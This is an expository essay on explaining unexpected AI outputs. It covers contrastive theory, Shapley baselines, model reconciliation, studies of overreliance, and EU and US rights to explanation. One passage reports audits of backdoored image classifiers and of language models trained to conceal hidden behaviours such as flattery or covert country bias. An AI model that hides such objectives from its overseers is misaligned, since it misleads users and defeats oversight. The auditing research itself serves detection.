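Philosophers have tried to define which differences count. David Lewis proposed citing an event in the history of P that would not have been part of the history of Q. In his example, he visited Melbourne rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash University, in Melbourne, invited him. Peter Lipton's *Difference Condition* is stricter, requiring a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. If Oxford had invited Lewis too, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, because it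 would not have been a reason for going to Oxford. It would fail Lipton's, which seems right, since two similar invitations would not explain the choice between them.

Miller also describes a test by Hesslow that is easy to apply to the loan model. A cause C explains why a case has some property, compared with a reference group, if two things are true:

1. Every member of the group would have had the property if C had applied to them.
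2. The case would not have had the property without C.

For B, the property is being refused, and the explanation changes with the group.

| B compared with | What explains the refusal |
|---|---|
| Established customers with B's income and no missed payments | The account is new |
| New customers with incomes up to 100 and no missed payments | The income is 120 |
| All applicants | The account is new and the income is above 100 but below 140 |

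The last row has to name both conditions, because neither is enough alone.

All three explanations are correct, and the bank can't choose among them just by knowing that B expected approval. It also has to know which people B has in mind. If B is thinking "people who earn this much always get loans", the bank should give the explanation in the first row.

Sometimes the person names the comparison. Miller distinguishes "rather than" questions, which have an imaginary foil, from questions such as "Why did you refuse me but approve my colleague?", which compare two real cases. A person may also compare the same case at two different times. Suppose the bank approved B for a loan last month, when B earned 95, and refused B another loan after a pay rise to 120. The explanation should then cite the pay rise rather than the account's age, because the account was new both times.

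### Why-questions without a foil

Some philosophers doubt that a foil is necessary. Temple argued that "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?", an ordinary question about a compound fact. Lipton replied that a full answer to Temple's version would have to include everything that caused P and everything that prevented Q, which is more than the person asking wants to know.

Temple has a point about models with only two outputs. "Refused" and "not approved" mean the same thing, so "rather than approved" adds nothing to B's question, and the useful contrast comes from the comparison with other customers.

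Some questions seem to have no foil, and Van Bouwel and Weber call these *plain-fact* questions. A trainee who wants to know how the model arrived at B's score needs only the calculation, 50 + 60 − 0 − 70 = 40. That is a good answer for a model with three features, but with several hundred, someone would have to decide which to mention, and a comparison is the obvious basis for deciding.

Plain-fact questions therefore exist, but they don't suit unusual outputs well, because calling an output unusual already compares it with something. The usual difficulty is that this foil is vague. For example, someone who sees a self-driving car veer off an empty road may have expected only that it would carry on normally. An explanation can then reasonably use a typical case as the default foil, as long as it names that case so that the reader can ask for a different comparison.

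### Choosing a baseline that matches the foil

Feature attributions always involve a comparison, because they measure contributions relative to a baseline. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) interprets Shapley values as answers to the question "Why *f*(*x*) rather than E(*f*(*x*))?", where *f*(*x*) is the output for this case and E(*f*(*x*)) is the average output. It points out that there may be no case with the average output. For example, if the bank's model outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and the bank approves three applicants in four, the average is 0.75. No applicant can receive that output, and B wasn't expecting it.

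In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) argue that people should choose a baseline that fits their question. If grading software gives an essay a B+, for example, the student should compare it with essays that received an A−, the next grade up, rather than with every essay submitted.

The table shows B's Shapley values for four baselines. The first two appeared earlier.

| Baseline | Its score | Income | Missed payments | Account age |
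|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 60 | +5 | +10 | −35 |
| Average over all applicants | 69.7 | −1.6 | +5 | −33.1 |
| Established customer with B's income and no missed payments | 110 | 0 | 0 | −70 |
| New customer with an income of 100 and no missed payments | 100 | −60 | 0 | 0 |

If B wonders why an established customer with the same income would have got the loan, only the third row answers the question. The whole 70-point difference is attributed to account age because nothing else differs. This also avoids dividing the deduction between two features that cause it jointly. But the row doesn't show the role of income, so B might conclude that every new customer loses 70 points. The explanation has to state that the deduction applies only at high incomes.

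Merrick and Taly prove that attributions measured against a group are the average of the attributions measured against each member, so a group containing unlike cases can give a useless result. Averaging the last two rows of the table gives −30 for income and −35 for account age, which don't help with either question. Merrick and Taly give the example of a model that predicts bicycle rentals. For one prediction, the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals because the positive and negative values mostly cancelled out, but it was the largest factor in more than 60% of the individual comparisons.

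The same result makes it possible to calculate how precise the attributions are. Software usually compares the case with a random sample of *N* others, so the 95% confidence interval for a feature is

average attribution ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the attributions) / √*N*.

With 100 comparisons, the interval for the hour of the day ran from −36 to 15, so the analysis could not show whether the hour had raised or lowered the prediction. With the full test set, the interval ran from 0.0 to 5.1. At the time, the standard SHAP software displayed a warning if users asked for more than 100 comparisons.

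Merrick and Taly also tested a case much like B's, in which a model trained on Lending Club data unexpectedly rejected a borrower with a high income, putting the risk of default at 0.28. Compared with all applicants, whose average risk was 0.14, the number of recently opened accounts contributed 0.10, while income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio contributed nothing. Compared with accepted applicants, whose average was 0.05, recently opened accounts contributed 0.11, debt-to-income ratio 0.03, and income and credit score 0.02 each. The second baseline is better because it revealed these minor factors, but the main reason stayed the same. The choice of baseline matters much more for the loan model in B's case.

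### Correcting the user's picture of the system

An output may also be unexpected because the person misunderstands how the system works. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) developed a method for finding the smallest correction to the person's understanding that would make the output expected. They call this *model reconciliation* and apply it to robots that plan sequences of actions.

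One of their examples is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before driving, or it may topple over. To move a block, Fetch picks it up, tucks in its arm, drives to the destination and puts the block down. A user who doesn't know about the risk of toppling expects it to pick up the block and drive off, so tucking in the arm looks like a waste of time. The user's picture lacks three facts:

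- Driving requires a tucked arm.
- Driving requires a lowered torso.
- Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso.

The first fact is enough by itself, because a user who knew it would have planned the same actions as the robot. Knowing only the second fact would not be enough, because the user would expect the robot to lower its torso directly.

Formally, if *H* is the set of facts in the user's picture and *H*′ is the corrected set, the method looks for the *H*′ that minimises

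|*H* Δ *H*′|, subject to the robot's plan being the cheapest one possible under *H*′.

Here *H* Δ *H*′ is the set of facts in only one of the two pictures, so the formula gives the number of corrections. Each correction must agree with the robot's actual model, which rules out convenient falsehoods.

The shortest explanation can fail when the user learns more. If the user later learns that driving requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking in the arm lowers it, the robot's plan would look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *monotonic* if no further correction can undo it. For Fetch, a monotonic explanation would also include the fact that tucking in the arm lowers the torso.

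B probably doesn't know one fact about the loan model, that it deducts points from customers who have both a new account and a high income. "New accounts lose 70 points" would be a simpler explanation and would also lead B to expect the refusal, but the method rules it out because it is false for a new customer with an income of 90. An engineer who knows the formula but thinks B's account is old needs to know when B opened the account instead.

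This is a useful way to decide what to leave out of an explanation. But Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the system knows the user's picture, and that the user can work out the best plan as well as the robot can. A bank rarely knows what an applicant believes about its model, so it would have to ask, or assume that B thinks like a typical applicant. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) adds that there may be several equally small corrections, which users do not value equally. A user study of the method, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), notes that people's abilities and preferences are hard to allow for even when their picture is known.

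A successful correction also doesn't show that the system is right. If the 70-point deduction is a mistake, B has only learned to expect it. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for this by letting the user dispute the explanation and ask for the robot's model to change instead. B can do that only if the explanation helps B judge whether the deduction is sound.

### What people chose in experiments

If contrastive theory is right, people who get an unexpected output should want to know why they didn't get the one they expected. Riveiro and Thill tested this in *That's (not) the output I expected!* (2021). They showed 181 participants the outputs of a program that classifies texts, each with either a factual explanation of why the program chose that output or a counterfactual explanation of why it chose that output instead of another. They predicted that factual explanations would suit expected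 outputs and counterfactual ones would suit unexpected outputs.

Only the first prediction held. When the output was unexpected, neither kind of explanation seemed appropriate, though there were signs that the counterfactual ones contained some of what people needed. Riveiro and Thill concluded that systems should find out what users expect, but that knowing those expectations isn't enough to explain an unexpected output well.

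*The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems* (2022) asked people what kind of explanation they would prefer. The minority who wanted an explanation of an expected output mainly wanted to know which features of the text had led to it. For unexpected outputs, people who answered in their own words slightly favoured a *mechanistic* explanation, which describes how the system's internal workings produced the output. People who chose from a list agreed less with one another about unexpected outputs than about expected ones.

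The preference was slight and depended on how the researchers asked the question, so it is weak evidence for any particular content. Even so, the two studies fit poorly with contrastive theory, which predicted a clear preference for the foil.

One possible reason is that many of the unexpected outputs looked like errors. Someone who sees a football report labelled "politics" may want to know what is wrong with the program, rather than which words separate the report from one labelled "sport". A description of how the program works seems more likely to tell them. Another possible reason is that the theory comes mostly from studies of how people explain everyday events to each other. Listeners in those studies already know roughly how barns catch fire or why people travel, but they may have no idea how a text classifier works. The counterfactual explanations in the first study may also not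 have been very good.

The experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities, but they suggest that naming the difference is not enough. In B's case, an explanation can easily both name the difference and describe the mechanism, for example "Your account is new, and that took 70 points off your score."

### Whether something went wrong

The Difference Condition identifies the same difference whether or not the refusal was a mistake. B's new account distinguishes B from an approved customer whether the deduction is a sensible precaution or nonsense. So B also needs to know where the oddity comes from.

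An unusual output may come from the *input*. If a clerk mistyped B's income, the bank should correct the form and run the model again. It may come from the *model*, which could have learned the deduction from a few loans that happened to go unpaid. The bank should then remove the deduction and review the other refusals it caused. Or it may come from the *world*, because new customers who declare high incomes may be riskier than others. In that case, the bank should check whether B is an exception.

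The bank often won't know which of these is true. It can compare the form with B's payslips in minutes, but it needs records of past loans to judge the deduction. The explanation should list what the bank has and hasn't checked.

The explanation should also include how certain each part of it is. The bank can be sure that B would have scored 110 with an older account, because it can run the model. The case for the deduction is less certain. Suppose it is based on 40 past loans, of which 12 (30%) went unpaid, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 45%. If only 5% of the bank's other loans go unpaid, the bank has good reason to be cautious. But 28 of those 40 borrowers repaid, and B may well do the same.

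Figures like these should not replace the reason. Miller's survey of research on explanation found that people are dissatisfied with statistical generalisations unless they also hear what causes the pattern. If the bank tells B only that "30% of such borrowers don't repay", B will still wonder why they don't. The survey also found that people rarely expect a complete list of causes and are used to hearing one or two, so the bank can leave out B's payment record, which had nothing to do with the refusal.

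Finally, B needs to know what to do, which may be to correct the form, contest the refusal or wait.

Others have drawn up similar lists. Doshi-Velez and colleagues, whose conditions for owing an explanation appeared earlier, suggest that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
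- Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same one?

The third question is the contrastive one. All three have clear answers for B, but none of them addresses how good the evidence for the deduction is.

Gregor and Benbasat's review of expert systems addresses this gap with the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme, which divides arguments into parts by function.

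| Part of the argument | Its job | In B's case |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States the conclusion | The bank should refuse the loan |
| Data | Gives the facts behind it | The account is two months old and the declared income is 120 |
| Warrant | Connects the facts to the claim | This combination costs 70 points |
| Backing | Supports the warrant | 12 of 40 similar loans went unpaid |
| Qualifier | Says how strong the claim is | Most such borrowers repaid |
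| Rebuttal | Names exceptions | The claim fails if payslips confirm the income |

MYCIN's answers to WHY contained data and warrants but no backing. Gregor and Benbasat expected explanations with Toulmin's structure to be more persuasive and to increase trust. A bad decision can also come with a persuasive explanation, so a better argument for the structure is that the last three rows give B something specific to dispute.

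### Legal requirements in late 2026

The main laws that could entitle B to an explanation depend on the effect of the decision, not on whether it was surprising. An applicant who expected to be refused because of a low income and several missed payments has the same rights as B.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people see the data that organisations hold about them. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. This right applies at least to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects.

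The EU Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, summarises the facts. A customer wanted a phone contract, but an algorithm rated her as financially unreliable. The company behind the rating refused to explain it, citing trade secrets among other defences. The court ruled that the company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles" it had actually used to reach the result.

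According to the judgment, a company cannot meet this duty just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

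The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain *high-risk* AI systems. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). A person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This last condition depends on the person's own view, as surprise does, but it concerns harm rather than whether the output was unexpected.

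Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, therefore considers it relevant only when the GDPR gives the person no right to an explanation. Article 86 could help B if a loan officer made the decision after looking at the score, because the decision would then not be fully automated.

It is unclear whether B could use Article 86 yet. The EU amended the AI Act's timetable in July 2026. Under the new version, given in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, including Article 86, which is not on the list of exceptions. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that the postponed rules include those for classifying systems as high-risk. For credit scoring, these rules apply from 2 December 2027, so Article 86 may have no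 practical effect for loan applicants until then. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow establishment of national authorities.

Article 86 also specifies little about what the explanation must contain. A business manual written for the Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs notes that the article gives companies no detailed instructions. BEUC wants official guidelines that link the explanation to the right to complain, and wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request.

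In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that takes *adverse action*, such as refusing credit, to send the applicant a notice that either gives the specific main reasons or explains how to get them. The reasons must be the ones the lender actually used, and saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough.

These notices can still be very uninformative. The official commentary on the Act's implementing regulation says that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice to B could list only "length of time account open" and "income", and B would probably assume the income was too low.

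The commentary also suggests two ways to select the reasons from a credit score. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. This is the same choice of baseline that Merrick and Taly discuss, and the two methods can produce different reasons. Both assume that each factor has its own points. The loan model makes its deduction for two factors jointly, so the bank would have to decide how to divide it between them.

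### An explanation for applicant B

The left-hand column below is a complete explanation of about 100 words. It assumes that B is thinking of established customers with similar incomes, and that a loan officer can waive the deduction.

| Text for B | Component |
|---|---|
| We refused your loan application, although we would have approved an established customer with your income and payment record. | The foil |
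| The difference is that your account is two months old. New accounts lose 70 points when the declared income is this high, which left you with 40. You needed 50. | The separating factor, and the correction to B's picture of the model |
| We have not checked the income on your form, €120,000. | A possible fault in the input |
| The deduction comes from only 40 past loans, 12 of them unpaid, so it may be wrong about you. | The evidence for the model's rule, and how certain it is |
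| If that income is wrong, tell us. If it is right, send us payslips and a loan officer will review the refusal. You can also reapply in ten months, without the deduction. | What B can do |

To avoid helping dishonest applicants, the text leaves out the income threshold.

A different foil would change the first two parts of the explanation. If the bank had approved B last month at an income of 95, those parts would have to include the fact that the pay rise triggered the deduction. The other parts could stay the same.

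A counterfactual method or SHAP could supply most of the first two parts by querying the model. The next two require the bank to look at B's documents and its own loan records, and the last depends on what the bank's staff are willing to reconsider.

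## Whether explanations help people catch wrong outputs

A loan officer who is surprised by B's refusal should let it stand if the 70-point deduction is sound and override it if the deduction is a mistake. Many researchers expect explanations to help people tell these cases apart. They use the term *overreliance* for following an AI system's output when it is wrong.

A fair test has to separate right outputs from wrong ones. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, explanations in plain language raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. They did not help participants override wrong advice. Participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At these rates, if the AI were right in 80% of cases, explanations would still raise the share of correct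 decisions from 64% to 67%, so a reader who saw only that total would consider them a success.

### Six job applicants and three wrong scores

*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) asked 218 people to rate, from 0 to 100%, how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a score from an algorithm. Three of the scores were accurate, based on ratings from six graduate students in organisational psychology. The other three were 40 points too low.

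Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features, such as English skills, had counted for or against the applicant. For the wrong scores, the researchers shifted the bars downwards too. One chart showed English counting against an applicant whose CV listed them as fluent, so anyone who compared the two could have found the mistake.

| Average response | Accurate scores | Wrong scores |
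|---|---|---|
| Expectation violation (1 to 5) | 2.74 | 3.36 |
| Trust in the algorithm (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 2.53 |
| Perceived competence of the algorithm (1 to 5) | 2.89 | 2.71 |
| Gap between the participant's rating and the score | 14.7 points | 26.9 points |

People did notice that something was wrong. Hunsicker and colleagues then used a *mediation analysis*, which splits an effect into a part that runs through an intermediate step and a part that doesn't. Accurate scores raised trust by 0.44 points compared with wrong ones. The part that ran through expectation violation was 0.45, leaving a direct effect of practically zero (−0.01). The result for perceived competence was similar. For the gap between rating and score, however, expectation violation accounted for only 5.3 of the 12.3 points. The rest could arise without any expectations of the algorithm, since someone who rated every applicant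 from the CV alone would also end up far from the wrong scores.

The charts made people feel that they understood the algorithm better (3.04 against 2.58 on a five-point scale), but didn't make the wrong scores any more unexpected. When the scores were accurate, the charts had little effect on people's ratings. When the scores were wrong, people who saw the charts stayed closer to them (*p* = 0.003). The effect was modest. The correlation between seeing charts and departing from a wrong score was −0.17, or about a third of a standard deviation if the groups were equal in size. The interaction between charts and accuracy has a partial η² of about 0.03, which means that it explains about 3% of the variation that other effects leave over. (The paper prints 0.03 for accuracy as well, but its *F* value of 239 implies about 0.53.)

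The study's design limits what we can conclude. The researchers found the charts' harmful effect in an exploratory analysis, which they ran after their main hypothesis about explanations had failed. They also made expectation violation central only while writing the paper, and participants rated their expectations and their trust at almost the same moment, so either could have influenced the other. The wrong scores were all much too low and went with the same three CVs, so the study can't show how people respond to small errors or to scores that are too high. Only about 40% of participants had experience as recruiters, although accounting for this didn't change the main results.

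### Unusual apartments and a fully visible model

The bar charts in that study were as wrong as the scores. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four earlier experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear formula. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula itself. The formula was a completely accurate description of the model, and seeing it still didn't help them.

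The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, however many bedrooms there were, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the researchers had invented to produce this error. Unlike the loan model, the formula had no special term for an unusual combination of features, and it needed one.

People who saw a simple version of the formula, with two features, were better at predicting the model's output. But people who saw a formula corrected the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment less than those who saw only the predictions. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model made better estimates than people with one, although the model helped a lot with ordinary apartments.

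Two changes to the procedure removed the gap between participants who saw the model's formula and those who didn't. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they learned that there was a model. Those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes about as well as the others. In the fourth, some participants read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Their estimates improved, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. The warning only directed their attention to the apartment, without explaining how the model worked.

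### Explanations compared with a plain confidence score

Many earlier studies found that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would therefore have improved their results. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

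Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for three tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as they were: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually a set of words that LIME had picked out.

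On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People working with the AI were right 89% of the time when they saw its confidence score, and 88% when they also saw LIME's highlights. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, even when a person had written them. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining only the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

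Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people reasons for the AI's second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. Doubting a recommendation helps only if the person can find the right answer without it.

Newer reviews agree that the average benefit is small. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. The table gives standardised differences, which are differences in performance divided by the standard deviation.

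| Comparison | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with explanations against AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without the studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the advice. Feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals did not differ significantly in how much they helped. Haag measured overall performance, so even the 0.09 may come from people following correct advice more often.

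### Where explanations did help

Explanations do sometimes help people catch wrong outputs. In Bansal and colleagues' study, explanations of the AI's chosen answer made people about 5 percentage points more accurate on the book reviews that the AI got wrong. Most people judged those reviews correctly without help, so the AI's mistakes may have been obvious enough to make people doubt it.

*Evidence that people can check* seems to help for a similar reason. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot that linked each claim about a dataset to the steps of the analysis behind it. In one experiment, people rated correct claims as more accurate with these links than with no explanation. In another, people rated incorrect claims as less accurate with the links than with no explanation or with the program code. The code contained the same analysis,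 but the links were probably easier to use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly found that people who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the AI less, while people who used its explanations tended to report relying on it more. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because sceptical people look at more evidence.

Having the evidence was not enough for Hunsicker and colleagues' participants, who had each CV on the same page as the chart. An explanation may need to take a form that leads people to the fact that would expose the error.

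*Expertise* has a less consistent effect. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of research on clinicians, found that explanations improved performance in five of the 13 studies that tested this, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In two studies, clinicians trusted the AI less after seeing its explanation of incorrect advice, as intended. People without medical training can benefit too. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, a study of people reading radiology reports, the AI's explanation led readers to the correct answer on some tasks that both they and the AI had got wrong at first. The study's interpretation is that the explanations prompted people to reflect on their own judgement.

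Judging first helped with the apartments, but it doesn't always help. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested three ways of making people look at a pair of faces before they saw any advice, and none significantly improved overall performance. When people could choose whether to see the advice, those who asked for it followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong, presumably because they were unsure. When they didn't ask, they avoided more of the AI's errors but made more of their own. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combines the person's judgement with the AI's without showing either to the other, and reports that this improves accuracy.

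Feedback may matter most, though the evidence is indirect. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies and compared each human–AI team with whichever member did better alone. Teams given explanations but no feedback on the right answers did 0.31 standard deviations worse than their better member. Teams given both explanations and feedback did 0.30 better, but the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Only ten of the studies gave any feedback, and none varied it experimentally.

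The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and their human-AI teams did better than either member alone, but they did equally well without explanations. Feedback is also limited in lending, because the bank sees repayment only from customers it approves and can't find out whether B would have repaid.

### Whether the tools reveal abnormal models

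Developers and auditors look for faults in a whole model as well as in single outputs. Researchers test explanation tools for this use by planting a fault and checking whether the tool exposes it.

In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) assembled 24 abnormal image classifiers and 12 normal ones. Ten of the abnormal models had large, obvious changes, which usually lowered their accuracy. The other 14 had subtler faults. Six contained a *backdoor*, which makes a model fail on any image with a hidden trigger. Four were trained on photos, some or all of which had the answer printed in the corner. Three were trained without any images of a certain class, and one was trained on photos with blurred faces.

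The tools were integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, two related methods, and *caricatures*, which are synthetic images that exaggerate what one layer of the network detects in a photo. For each photo, Denain and Steinhardt calculated an anomaly score:

*A* = (average distance from the suspect model's picture to the normal models' pictures) / (average distance between the normal models' pictures).

A tool detected a model if the model's average score over 50 photos was higher than every normal model's. The table shows how many models each tool detected.

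| Tool | Obvious changes (10 models) | Backdoors (6) | Printed answers (4) | Missing class or blurred faces (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caricatures | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Guided Grad-CAM, the fifth tool, did exactly as well as Grad-CAM. The tools were most reliable at detecting faults that an ordinary accuracy test would usually have caught.

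A second test measured whether the tools could pick out the photos on which a model behaved abnormally. For backdoored models, integrated gradients gave a photo with the trigger a higher anomaly score than a normal photo at least 94% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the same tool had missed five of the six backdoored models in the first test, probably because that test used ordinary photos without the trigger. For models with a missing class, only 2 of 33 results passed the threshold for acceptable performance, even with photos that brought out the abnormal behavior.

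Denain and Steinhardt meant the tests to be easy. For example, they used a dozen normal models for comparison, which auditors rarely have. But a computer measured the distances between pictures, so the tests don't show what a person would have noticed. Someone might spot a meaningful detail that barely affects the distance, or overlook a difference that the computer can measure.

Newer audits look for hidden behaviour in language models. Samuel Marks and colleagues audited a model with a hidden objective in 2025, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reuses some of their techniques on 56 models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and training has made it less likely to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates a model and makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeds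 if any of them is right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that writes many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a method that pushes the model's internal values towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all sent the model many varied prompts without looking inside it. Tools that inspect or change the model's internal values raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but made almost no difference on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations.

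Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence when tested separately but didn't help the agent. They say the agent used the tool too little, couldn't tell useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. People have similar trouble with explanations. A more capable agent or a human expert might make better use of the same tools, so the results don't show that looking inside a model is useless.

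### Why explanations fail to expose errors

An explanation describes the model, so it can't by itself show whether the output matches the world. Even a perfect explanation of B's refusal doesn't show whether the deduction is sound, and an explanation of A's approval would look ordinary even though A never repaid. Readers who have nothing to compare an explanation with can only judge whether it sounds right.

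The most common account of overreliance is that people mistake plausibility for correctness. In *Explanations considered harmful* (2024), Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues call it the "white box paradox" when a persuasive explanation makes people trust wrong advice. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that people may treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of a good system. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a study of AI fact-checking on health claims, supports part of this. Advice with a bad explanation changed people's beliefs as much as advice with no explanation. More plausible explanations were more persuasive, but the quality of the explanation mattered much less than whether people got any advice.

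A bad explanation can do harm even when the output is right. *Don't be Fooled* (2024), an experiment with 160 people, found that incorrect explanations of correct AI advice taught participants faulty reasoning, which still affected them after they stopped working with the AI. For example, a loan officer who is given the wrong reason for correctly refusing one applicant may apply that reason to the next applicant.

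The apartment experiments point to *overload* instead. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people busy with the formula overlooked the strange number of bathrooms, and the success of the warning fits this account. They also suspect *anchoring*, in which people start from a number they have already seen and don't move far enough from it. Participants in the first two experiments had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own price, and those who understood the formula would have started from a figure that was too high. Removing that step in the fourth experiment didn't close the gap by itself, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation. Overload is a less likely cause in the hiring study, where the chart had only five bars.

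The two accounts imply different remedies. Hiding the formula until someone asks for it would reduce overload, but it would do little to help people who are given a short, clear explanation that is wrong.

The explanation may also have *low fidelity* on the input that prompted the question. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a wrong output from an unfaithful explanation of it, and recommends checking for unfaithfulness before any user testing. Checking average fidelity isn't enough, because the bank's surrogate would pass and still be wrong about B. An officer who believed the surrogate might override the refusal, which would be a mistake if the deduction were sound.

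Bove and colleagues also describe faithful explanations that contradict each other. This may happen because two methods rely on different assumptions, or because the model's output changes abruptly between similar cases, as the loan model's does for new customers just above an income of 100. Users may take such a contradiction as proof that the system is unfair or broken. In the loan example, the contradictory explanations would describe the model correctly, and the officer would still have to find out why the bank set the cutoff there.

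## Explaining unusual outputs of language models

The loan model has three inputs and two possible decisions. A *language model*, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and writes more text, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software picks one. An odd answer is harder to explain than B's refusal because it usually comes from many of these steps, each with many possible tokens.

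Language models have no fixed list of input features. A prompt may be one sentence or a hundred pages, and the analyst has to decide whether to treat words, sentences or whole documents as the inputs. An unusual output also has many possible foils, the outputs the person might have expected instead. B expected approval, but someone who gets a strange paragraph may have expected a different fact, a different tone, or the reply "I don't know".

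The answer can also vary between runs, because the software usually picks tokens partly at random. If an odd answer turns up in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance that it won't appear in 20 repeats. An explanation then needs to cover why the probability was 5% rather than almost zero, since the answer's appearance in a particular run may be a matter of chance.

Some language models work as *agents*, which take a series of actions such as searching files and editing programs. An odd result may come from a step taken hours earlier, so someone has to find that step before they can explain the result.

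Finally, anyone can ask a language model to explain what it did, so its own account is the easiest explanation to get.

### Five places to look for a cause

| Method | Scope | Access | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation: ask the model why it gave an answer | One answer | Queries | Text |
| Written reasoning: read what the model wrote before answering | One answer | Queries, if the developer displays the reasoning | Text |
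| Prompt attribution: measure the effect of each part of the prompt | One answer | Queries that return probabilities, or gradients | Numbers |
| Training-data attribution: find the training examples responsible | One answer or a general habit | The training data, and usually the model's internal values | Examples |
| Circuit tracing: follow the computation from input to output | One answer | All the model's internal values | A diagram |

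*Prompt attribution* applies the idea of feature attribution to text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the prompt and the tokens before it. One simple method deletes part *i* of the prompt and calculates

effect of part *i* = log P(answer | whole prompt) − log P(answer | prompt without part *i*).

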